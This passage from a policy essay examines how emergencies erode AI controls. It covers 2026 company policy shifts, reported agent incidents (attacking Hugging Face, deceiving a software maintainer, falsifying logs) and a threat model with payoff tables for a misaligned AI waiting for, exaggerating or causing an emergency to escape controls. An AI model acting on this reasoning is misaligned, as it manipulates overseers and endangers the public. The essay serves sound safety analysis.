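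These conditions are better than none, and the public acknowledgement would let outsiders notice the loosening. But they tie OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful frontier developer. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten and OpenAI's scored eight. If a competitor released a dangerous model with safeguards of three, OpenAI could drop to four and still be the more protective of the two. Each company that copied the clause could do the same, and the small increases in risk would add up.

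The clause also resembles the Geneva Protocol reservations that let states use gas in retaliation for a gas attack. Those reservations may have helped to deter attacks. But if OpenAI weakens its safeguards, it mostly puts the public at risk, so the threat to do so gives a careless competitor no reason to hold back.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that stopping alone would leave less careful companies to develop the most advanced models.

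The new policy was probably not a response to Hegseth's ultimatum, though he delivered it on the same day. A policy of that length takes months to write, and the change concerned commercial rivals, not the Pentagon. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because of rivalry, which has no natural end. It kept its two limits on military use even when the government threatened it directly.

### How far China limits an American slowdown

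By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He called for "pacing", or developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. But he also argued that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further.

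Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. They seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better. Unless people decide in advance how large a lead is enough, they will always want a larger one. Qian thinks anxiety about China draws on advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power.

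Slowing down may also shrink the American lead less than expected, because Chinese developers learn from American ones. They train on the answers of American models (distillation) and buy specialised training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice its present lag. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The article concludes that delaying releases would probably preserve the American lead, while limiting computing power or automated research would reduce it but probably not eliminate it.

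The table shows how much the American lead depends on China's response. It assumes that the United States starts seven months ahead, that both countries normally advance at the same speed, and that American developers then slow to half speed. The lead is given in months of progress at normal speed.

| Length of the American slowdown | Lead if China keeps its speed | Lead if China loses a quarter of its speed | Lead if China also slows by half |
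|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 1 year | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 years | China leads by 5 | 1 | 7 |

If the United States developed AI at half speed for two years, it would delay the next stage by one year. This is the low end of what Amodei wants, since he wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. China would catch up after 14 months if it kept its speed, but would still be just behind after two years if it slowed by a quarter.

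According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data taken by distillers by 90% to 99%. If the protections keep working, Chinese developers should fall further behind, which would give the United States more room to slow down. But those developers would also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less, and the United States would lose more of its lead with each month of slowing.

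Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. He argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a research lead of a few months, and that computing power will matter more as AI does more of the research itself. He also considers how this could fail, for instance if export controls on chips break down or China pools its computing power and American companies can't.

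Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts that the US lead over China is limited, but treats the rivalry as a reason to seek an agreement before loosening limits. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any estimate of the lead allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

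In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) also rejects a pause because of AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound everyone. That is a good question for anyone who cites China as a reason to loosen limits. Those who would still refuse such a pause have another reason and should argue for it.

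### The pauses of 2026

If rivalry always won, no frontier developer would hold back voluntarily. In 2026 two of them did.

| Date | What the company held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held its largest planned run until the 28th | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models | An agent in training had got round its internet restrictions |
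| Late September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| 30 November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general release of new advanced models | A higher standard of safety, with no incident behind it |

OpenAI's pauses came after embarrassing failures and under intense public scrutiny. They are evidence that danger from the technology itself can lead to tighter limits even during a race. They also seem to have been short, since OpenAI's customers could use a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

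Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence because no incident forced it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He estimates that American models are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay would use up between a tenth and a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers keep their current pace. The more immediate risk is that OpenAI or Google gets ahead, and an American law binding all three companies would remove that risk without an agreement with China.

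The six-week delay may have cost Anthropic less than such arguments assume. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after it had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster, though one day's share price proves little, and Amodei wrote that holding models back had led to "costly delays".

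None of these pauses lasted longer than the lead over China, so they don't test the hard case, in which safety work takes longer than the lead allows. They are also easy to reverse. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models under a law that would also bind Anthropic's competitors. The difference roughly indicates how much less cautious a company thinks it has to be when it acts alone.

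Anthropic plans to begin training in January, though it may extend the delay. If a competitor releases a much stronger model before then, Anthropic's response will be better evidence of how strong competitive pressure is than its announcement was.

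## Whether an AI system could foresee and exploit the pressure

The officials and companies that wanted looser AI limits in 2026 cited hackers, missiles and China. A misaligned AI system could use the same dangers for its own ends. Premise 4 is that an AI system could foresee how danger loosens controls, and premise 5 is that it could gain from this and would act on it. Until recently, both premises rested mostly on speculation. Researchers have now measured how well AI systems forecast events and change people's minds. In July 2026, AI agents also attacked real targets during two tests, leaving long records of what they did.

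### Waiting for an emergency, exaggerating one or causing one

Suppose the garrison in the shelled town uses an AI system to study drone pictures. A control limits the system to advice, so it can mark targets on a map, but only a soldier can aim a gun. Suppose also that the system is misaligned and could pursue its aims better if it controlled the guns.

An AI system that marks targets for artillery could exploit an emergency in three ways. It could wait for one, until the shelling becomes so heavy that the commander connects the system to the guns. It could exaggerate one, by reporting sixty enemy guns when the pictures show thirty. Or it could cause one, by marking a target that the enemy is certain to avenge. A system that waits does nothing wrong before the commander makes the exception, so until then there is nothing to detect except its aims. An inflated count might pass for an honest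 mistake. Investigators can trace a strike on the wrong target back to the map.

The best-known story about waiting is *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. An American company called OpenBrain discovers that its AI has been lying to its researchers. In the story's "race" ending, the company carries on because China is only months behind. The AI then uses the race as an excuse to get itself deployed more and more widely, including in the armed forces. It may overstate the danger from China, but it doesn't need to invent one, because China has already stolen one of the company's models.

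In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story in which an AI called Sable causes an emergency by secretly spreading a disease. People come to depend on AI for the cures, and anyone who then wants to restrict AI has to explain to patients why their treatment should wait.

A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a hypothetical rogue AI that creates or amplifies a crisis with disinformation and presents itself as the only solution, even if the crisis is about rogue AI. The post's only evidence is a 2016 survey in which a third of Americans believed in a conspiracy that the researchers had made up. Agreement with a false statement in a survey doesn't show that disinformation could cause enough panic to change a law.

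In these scenarios, the writers decided how people would react, so the plan's success is not evidence that it would work in reality. The scenarios do help to show what such a plan requires. For premise 4, the system must be able to predict how people will react to a danger. For premise 5, it must also be able to influence them, have aims that looser controls would serve, and expect to get away with it.

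### Whether AI systems can predict human reactions

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. One system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions drawn from prediction platforms, which no AI had done before. Those questions often concern one-off events, as a question about the next emergency would.

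Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round of forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it plans a new human round this autumn. Tournaments in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time avoid this problem. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won such a tournament, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

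AI systems are now very good at estimating how likely an event is, but exploiting an emergency would require answering a harder question. An ordinary forecast might estimate the chance that OpenAI will release a cyber model with fewer refusals by the end of August. A conditional forecast would estimate that chance if AI agents break into a large company in July. To plan around the break-in, a system would also have to know whether the break-in would itself make the release more likely. In this case it probably made little difference, because OpenAI seems to have planned the release before the attack. A system that noticed only that the release followed the break-in could easily have concluded, wrongly, that one caused the other.

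AI systems are weaker at these harder questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. Researchers there think AI is still behind the best human forecasters at this. At least one company offers something like causal forecasts, but nobody has studied how well they work. The institute is trying to find out with a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which they can't do with a real emergency.

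Forecasts about AI itself have a particularly poor record. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This summer they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. Decisions about AI controls depend heavily on how fast AI is improving, so a system planning around those decisions would have to forecast AI progress, where the usual methods do worst.

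The agents that attacked Hugging Face also misjudged the people testing them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they expected an automated judge to read the record of their work and disqualify any solution reached by forbidden means. OpenAI was not using such a judge, so hundreds of agents broke into a company partly to learn about a check that did not exist. They had taken the idea from a published paper about the test, so the mistake was understandable, and it is weak evidence of how well they would predict a parliament's behaviour. But it shows that a system can be excellent at breaking into computers and still be wrong about a simple fact about its overseers.

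How much forecasting ability a system needs depends on whether it waits for an emergency or causes one. A system that waits needs to predict only that danger sometimes loosens controls, which any model could learn from its training data. One that causes an emergency must also predict whether that emergency would loosen controls or tighten them, since danger can do either.

### Whether AI systems can influence people

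*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated how far they agreed with a position on British policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table gives the change in agreement minus the comparison group's change, in points out of 100.

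| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics, been paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

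The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters sent 54 after about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell which of their partner's claims were inaccurate. This matters most for exaggeration, since inflated claims about a threat might persuade people as well as an honest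 report.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading would hinder an attempt to change society's views for good, but an emergency exception needs support only until somebody grants it, and renewing one tends to be easier than getting the first. The exception could therefore remain in place after opinion had returned to where it started.

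The conditions were also easier for the AI than an emergency would be. Participants had volunteered for a paid study and typically spent 14 minutes talking to a stranger, with nobody arguing the other side. A minister deciding whether to relax a control has advisers who disagree with one another and an opposition looking for mistakes. No participant was asked to set aside a control because of a danger. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade people, so the experiments measure its ability to do so but don't test whether a system would do this unprompted.

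In one recent case, an AI agent put pressure on a real gatekeeper. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access and the developers' filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

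A maintainer's approval is a control because it determines what gets into software that other people will run. The agent therefore tried to influence someone responsible for a control, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. But it did not cite an emergency, and one careful person was enough to stop it. AISI takes limited comfort from that because in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agent from succeeding.

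### Whether AI systems have aims that looser controls would serve

METR looked for the agents' reasons for attacking Hugging Face in the text they wrote as they worked. It sampled 100 agents from the hour when the most agents joined, and counted more than one reason per agent where applicable. Ninety-seven showed interest in the program that scored the test, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Two-thirds had a broader interest in gaining passwords or computing resources, and about a fifth wanted to help the other agents. For around 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand or reach the scoring program.

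On this evidence, the agents attacked Hugging Face to do well in a test. Others then used the attack to argue for looser safeguards, but METR reports no sign that the agents intended or had considered this. All the main coordinators that METR identified had stopped running by early on 12 July, nine days before OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access scheme, so the timing would also have been odd if they had intended it.

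The finding is less certain than the round numbers make it seem. The investigators had more than a thousand very long records and only six days at OpenAI, so they left most of the reading to AI agents and did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers. METR noticed that the AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying, and could not rule out that the readers had lied. The text a model writes as it works may also omit some of the causes of its behaviour.

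The agents' modest aims are only partly reassuring. Two-thirds of the sample sought more access because access is useful for almost any difficult task. A system can benefit from fewer limits without having power as a goal. AISI took a similar view of its own case, describing the deception as a by-product of pursuing the exercise. In some runs a faulty prompt had made the task appear to have no permitted solution, but the agent also overstepped in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI could not establish when the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people.

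Still, the plan in premise 5 requires a system to care about what happens after its current task, as well as to be persistent, because exceptions take days or months to arrive. Some of the agents at OpenAI made sacrifices for others that would continue after them, by passing on their notes or risking their own score to produce information. This is the nearest thing in the records to caring about what happens after a run ends. But they did this for other agents on the same test, which is much less than planning to loosen the rules for future models.

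The exceptions of 2026 probably wouldn't have helped a misaligned system much either. They mostly changed what a model would tell a vetted human. A system pursuing its own aims would presumably benefit more from weaker monitoring and from access to the internet, passwords and computing power, but controls in these areas became tighter. OpenAI deactivated the research model that had carried out most of the attack and paused some of its training, and AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. People restricted AI agents because they blamed them for the attack. A system would have more to gain from a danger that people blamed on someone else, as happens in both *AI 2027* and the Sable story.

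It is still unclear why the agents behaved as they did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR urged developers soon after the attack to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones and how training had produced them. METR's own August investigation did not cover the agents' training or whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

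### Whether a system would expect to get away with it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote about getting past automated security checks, but METR found that they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Many were also keen to falsify the record of their own actions to fool an automated judge they imagined. In about 1,300 records, METR found between three and six in which an agent considered telling a human what was going on, and none did so. Most of the agents seem to have treated people as irrelevant to the task, whereas agents plotting against their overseers would have had good reason to think about them more.

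The agent in the AISI test was more attentive to people. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It was concealing its conduct from people, though again to further a hacking exercise.

A system that based its expectations on these events would find mixed evidence. AISI's agents acted against outsiders between 25 and 28 July before the security team noticed unusual traffic, but the team then contained the problem within about an hour. At OpenAI, agents had been using message boards without permission during training since May, according to a company talk that METR cites. But investigators eventually reconstructed and published most of what the agents had done. One of those investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot"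 and thinks it might be the last. If later systems are better at hiding, known incidents could become less frequent even as the danger rises.

### When acting would pay

The earlier calculation about people who profit from emergencies assumed that anyone who escaped discovery was certain to gain. An AI system trying to get a control loosened also needs someone to grant an exception. Let *p* be the chance of an exception and *G* the system's gain from it. As before, *q* is the chance of discovery and *L* the loss from it. The system can expect to gain by acting if *pG* is greater than *qL*.

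Suppose that an AI system that causes an emergency has a 30% chance of gaining an exception worth 10 and a 10% chance of being discovered and losing 50. The expected gain is 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so causing the emergency isn't worthwhile. Halving the chance of discovery reduces the expected loss to 2.5, which makes it worthwhile. The break-even point is a 6% chance of discovery. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones to within a factor of ten.

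Passing this test means that causing an emergency is better for the system than doing nothing, but not necessarily better than waiting or exaggerating. The table adds invented figures for those two options and keeps the gain at 10 and the loss at 50.

| What the system does | Chance of an exception | Expected gain | Chance of discovery | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 10% | 1 | 0% | 0 | +1 |
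| Exaggerates | 20% | 2 | 1% | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Causes an emergency | 30% | 3 | 10% | 5 | −2 |
| Causes one, with discovery half as likely | 30% | 3 | 5% | 2.5 | +0.5 |

Even in the last row, causing an emergency is the worst of the three choices. The chance of discovery would have to fall below 3% before causing one became a better choice than exaggerating a threat. If the real figures are close to these, overseers should worry less about sabotage than about a system that slightly overstates threats in its reports.

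A plan that involves many agents is harder to keep secret. If each of 700 agents, roughly the number that attacked Hugging Face, had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the plan away, the chance that at least one would do so is about 50%. Discovery would probably also end the exception, since few people would keep a control relaxed for a system that had frightened them into relaxing it.

The loss may be smaller for an AI system than for a person. Developers replace their models every few months, so a system about to be retired has little left to lose. At OpenAI, agents that believed they had already spoiled their chances were sometimes willing to take part in experiments that would end their run. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one wrote, according to METR. With a loss of 20 instead of 50, causing an emergency would be worthwhile for the system even at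 the original 10% chance of discovery.

The inequality describes a system that compares its options and picks the best. Today's agents don't seem to work that way. METR found that the agents attacking Hugging Face often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, only a general hope of finding something useful. An agent like that might cause an emergency even when another option would serve it better, and the inequality would not predict this.

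### How anyone could prove the suspicion wrong

A system waiting to exploit an emergency behaves well in the meantime, and so does a system with no hidden aims. If good behaviour is treated as a sign of patience and bad behaviour as a sign of misalignment, no behaviour can count as evidence that a system has no hidden aims. Anyone who finds stories about such waiting systems convincing should therefore say what would change their mind.

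Exaggeration is the easiest of the three to test. Researchers could give a system the same evidence about a threat many times and vary only the consequence of a high estimate. In half the cases, a high estimate would lead to looser limits on the system itself, and in the other half to the purchase of more fire engines. If the estimates were the same in both halves, that would count against the suspicion, at least for that system and as long as it did not recognise the test. If they were higher when a high estimate would loosen the system's own limits, that would be a reason for concern that does not depend on the story about Sable.

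Investigators can test whether an AI system caused an emergency only after the fact, by tracing events. The anthrax case shows how hard that can be even when the suspect is human. If a system is instead waiting for an emergency to happen, that may be impossible to detect from its behaviour alone. Researchers might one day read a system's aims from its internal workings, but until they can do that reliably, the claim that a particular system is waiting remains a guess.

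### Defenders will have AI too

In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the scenario in *AI 2027* gives one AI extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences stay much as they are. He argued that a world with such an AI would also have far better medicine, computer security and tools for checking what people are told.

His objection applies well to exaggeration. A minister who hears from one system that sixty guns surround the town can ask another to count them. The second system could also check claims as fast as the first produced them, which Hackenburg and colleagues found people can't do. If AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters, officials could also use them to estimate how likely a threat is before agreeing to relax any controls.

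This works only if the second system is independent of the first. The METR investigation is a warning, because the same model took part in the attack and helped to explain it. Two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes or, in the worst case, share the same aims. Governments can reduce this risk by using models from different companies, but there are few frontier developers and they train their models in similar ways. Direct observation by a person may be more useful than a third AI opinion.

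Attackers may also have the advantage of timing, because a false alarm only has to be believed until the exception is granted, and a careful check may take longer than that.

### Whether people need any help from an AI

People create the pressure in premises 1 to 3 without help from AI, as the beet growers did when they kept their insecticide for years. *AI 2027* makes a similar point about its plot, in which the AI easily talks people into wider deployment because they already wanted it.

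The more likely people are to loosen controls on their own, the less reason an AI system has to risk causing an emergency. Suppose there is already a 25% chance that people will grant the exception unprompted. Waiting is then worth 2.5 in the terms used above. Causing an emergency would raise the chance to 30%, which adds only 0.5 to the expected gain and still brings an expected loss of 5.

This makes a deliberate AI plot less likely, but it doesn't make the result any safer, because a misaligned system can use the access an exception provides even if it did nothing to bring the exception about. The system that gets the access doesn't need to have long-term plans either, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

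Human demand for looser limits would also make an AI's influence harder to detect. If a ministry asks for them after an attack, and its AI adviser recommended the same thing, the adviser may have persuaded the ministry or merely agreed with it. To tell which, an investigator would have to compare the ministry's requests with those of similar ministries that took no advice from the system, and few governments keep the records needed to do this.

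## How to allow for real emergencies and keep the control

Refusing every exception would prevent abuse but leave people in real danger without help. Exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, suggest that exceptions can last for years and still shrink. Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries agreed to stop using it by 2005. A government could still apply for a "critical use" exemption if it named the crop and the quantity and showed that growers had no workable alternative. A technical panel examined each application, and each exemption covered a set year. The American exemption fell from about 9,500 tonnes for 2005 to 235 tonnes for 2016, and the United States has not had one since.

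The same treaty sets no limit on methyl bromide for killing pests in traded goods, and that use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide. It may simply be harder to replace, since importing countries often insist on it, so the rules need not explain the whole contrast. But the conditions on critical uses come close to six tests that should separate an exception that protects people from one that starts erosion:

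1. Someone who does not gain from the exception confirms the danger.
2. Nothing less dangerous would serve.
3. The permission names its users and uses.
4. It expires unless someone renews it on fresh evidence.
5. Users log what they do, and somebody else reviews the log.
6. The authorities can undo it.

### Confirming the danger and looking for alternatives

People who would gain from an exception tend to overstate the danger, often sincerely, so someone else should confirm it. In 2021 the British government let beet growers in England use seed treated with a banned neonicotinoid only if Rothamsted Research, an agricultural institute, forecast that virus yellows would affect more than 9% of the crop. It forecast about 8%, so growers did not use the treated seed. A year later the forecast was 69%, and growers used the seed.

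Outside confirmation achieves little if the person confirming hears only one side. Between 1979 and 2012, the secret American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents normally heard only from the government, and it rejected 11 of roughly 34,000 applications. That figure may exaggerate how lenient the judges were, because officials could have withdrawn or amended weak applications before the judges ruled.

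Asking whether something less dangerous would work helps prevent exceptions that nobody needs, which add risk without protecting anyone. The methyl bromide rules made applicants look for substitutes, and the exemptions shrank as growers found substitutes that worked. This test fails when an exception has run so long that nobody remembers how to manage without it, as happened in Belgian beet farming. It also fails during an attack, when there is no time to try alternatives. A hospital can avoid that problem by finding out in advance which AI models will analyse its logs.

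### Names, dates and logs

When a rule lists the permitted users and uses, somebody has to decide on each addition, and others can notice it. The EU's exception for COVID-19 trials named one disease, so companies developing gene therapies had to wait for ordinary legislation. Loose wording, like the "such as" in President Ford's order on tear gas, defeats the purpose by allowing unlisted uses. But a tight list leaves out people nobody thought of. OpenAI's Daybreak tiers admit approved organisations, so a small clinic attacked on a Sunday needs a way to join within hours.

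An expiry date makes supporters of an exception argue for keeping it, instead of leaving its opponents to campaign for its removal. But renewal must depend on evidence. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. The law requires them only to publish a notice. By contrast, the American drug regulator allowed hospitals to give hydroxychloroquine to COVID-19 patients in March 2020 and withdrew the permission in June, after trials found no benefit.

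Logging makes it possible to let people act in an emergency without asking permission first. An American pilot in an emergency may break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires, and the regulator can demand a written report afterwards. This has not made rule-breaking routine, probably because radar and flight recorders show what happened, the pilot shares the danger, and the emergency ends when the aircraft lands. When a company uses a less restricted AI model, logs may show what it did, but the company may not share the danger and the emergency may have no clear end. Logs also lose their value when there are too many exceptions to check, as with hospital overrides, or when the only reviewer is the company that sells the access.

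### What nobody can undo

Being able to withdraw an exception limits the damage when the other tests have failed, because the authorities can still stop the use if the forecast was wrong or the user was dishonest. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can cut off access within minutes, but users keep whatever they have already learned or produced.

Stockpiles are much harder to reverse. The United States began destroying its chemical weapons in 1990 and finished in July 2023, eleven years after its final treaty deadline, even though it knew where the weapons were. Published model weights would be harder still to eliminate, because nobody knows where all the copies are.

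Publishing weights in an emergency permanently changes who may use the model, so it is not really an exception, and a government or company should examine it as openly as any other permanent change. Some defenders need a model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did to keep stolen keys in-house. A developer could lend them a copy on locked hardware. Someone might still steal the copy, but that is a smaller risk than giving the model to everyone.

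### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains an emergency exception. It lists high-risk uses of AI, such as ranking emergency calls, running safety systems for water supplies and judging the reliability of evidence for the police. Before a system for one of these uses is sold or put into use, it needs a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, logging and human oversight. Article 46, in the text published by the Council of the EU, lets national authorities allow a system before that assessment is complete.

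Suppose a flood overwhelms a region's emergency call centre, and the centre wants to rank calls with an AI system that has not yet been assessed. The market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, must receive a justified request. It may then allow a specific system in its own country for exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, or the protection of the environment or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

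The authority then informs the European Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within 15 days, the permission counts as justified. If a state objects, or the Commission doubts that the permission is lawful, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the permission is justified. If it is not, the national authority must withdraw it.

In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities may start using the system without permission, provided that they request it during or after the use "without undue delay". If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard all the results.

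For most high-risk uses, the provider normally carries out the assessment itself, so the emergency route adds an outside check. But the market surveillance authority has to decide that the system complies before the assessment is finished, possibly during a flood, and will probably have to rely on what the provider tells it. When police facial recognition needs an outside assessment, the same authority carries that out too, so it would be postponing its own check.

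The urgent route also needs a deadline in hours or days. American law has one for emergency surveillance without a court order. A 1978 law gave officials 24 hours to apply to the court, but Congress extended the limit to 72 hours in 2001, after the September attacks, and to seven days in 2008.

Article 46 has probably applied since 2 August 2026, but no system will need the assessment it lets authorities waive until December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The regulation did not postpone Article 46, which is in a different part of the same chapter. For most regulated products, the laws on those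 products cover emergency exceptions instead of Article 46.

The amended Act also makes a much broader allowance for older systems. The rules do not cover a model already on the market when they begin to apply, unless its design changes significantly, and new units of that model are exempt too. Older systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A police force could therefore buy an established model in 2028 without needing an emergency exception. The EU postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were late, not in response to any danger.

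Here is how Article 46 does on the six tests.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent confirmation | Partly | An authority decides and other states can object, but in urgent cases the user judges the danger first |
| Nothing less dangerous would serve | No | Nobody has to compare alternatives |
| Named users and uses | Partly | It covers a specific system in one country, but can let the provider sell to any customer there |
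| Expiry | Partly | It lasts only while the assessment continues, with no maximum length and no fresh evidence of danger |
| Logging and review | Mostly | The requirements include automatic logs, and the Commission hears of each permission, but not of sensitive police data |
| Can be undone | Partly | The authority can withdraw it, but that does not undo an arrest or answer a missed call |

The duty to discard results may also conflict with the need for review. If the police arrest the wrong man because of a face match and the authority then refuses permission, he will want the record of that match. The article does not say whether the police must keep a copy for him.

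A better score would not guarantee a better outcome. The EU's exception for pesticides has a necessity test and a time limit, yet beet growers kept using their insecticide for years. Article 46 also does not cover the disputes of 2026, because the Act excludes military uses and Hugging Face's difficulty was with the safeguards that developers set for their own general-purpose models.

### When review is worth the wrongful refusals

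Checking requests takes time, and reviewers sometimes refuse people in real danger. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 emergency requests for a less restricted model, and 950 of the requests are genuine. If its reviewers reject 90% of the false requests and 10% of the genuine ones, they turn down 45 false requests and 95 genuine ones.

| Requests | Admitted | Turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 855 | 95 |
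| False | 5 | 45 |

Compared with admitting everyone, review stops 45 false requests but wrongly refuses 95 genuine ones. Review is better than admitting everyone if one false admission does more than about 2.1 times the harm of one wrongful refusal (95 divided by 45). Compared with refusing everyone, review admits 855 genuine requests and 5 false ones. Refusing everyone is better than review only if a false admission does more than 171 times the harm of a wrongful refusal (855 divided by 5).

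With these numbers, review is the best of the three policies across a wide range. A stolen password tool might do ten times as much harm in a criminal's hands as its absence does to a defender. For a pathogen that could start a pandemic, that ratio might well exceed 171, which is a reason to treat the two differently.

The lower limit rises quickly as false requests become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 were false, the same reviewers would stop 9 of them and refuse 99 genuine ones, so a false admission would have to do 11 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Delay also raises the limit. In the original example, if waiting does each of the 855 successful applicants a tenth as much harm as a refusal would, the limit rises from 2.1 to 4. Reviewers could reduce this harm by admitting urgent cases provisionally and checking them within a day, although some of the impostors would have finished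 by then.

This kind of review only removes false requests, but a control can start to weaken with a genuine one. The siege of the shelled town was real, and the gunners still had their chlorine in October. Access for the 855 admitted users therefore still needs to be limited to named uses and have an expiry date.

### Absolute bans against built-in exceptions

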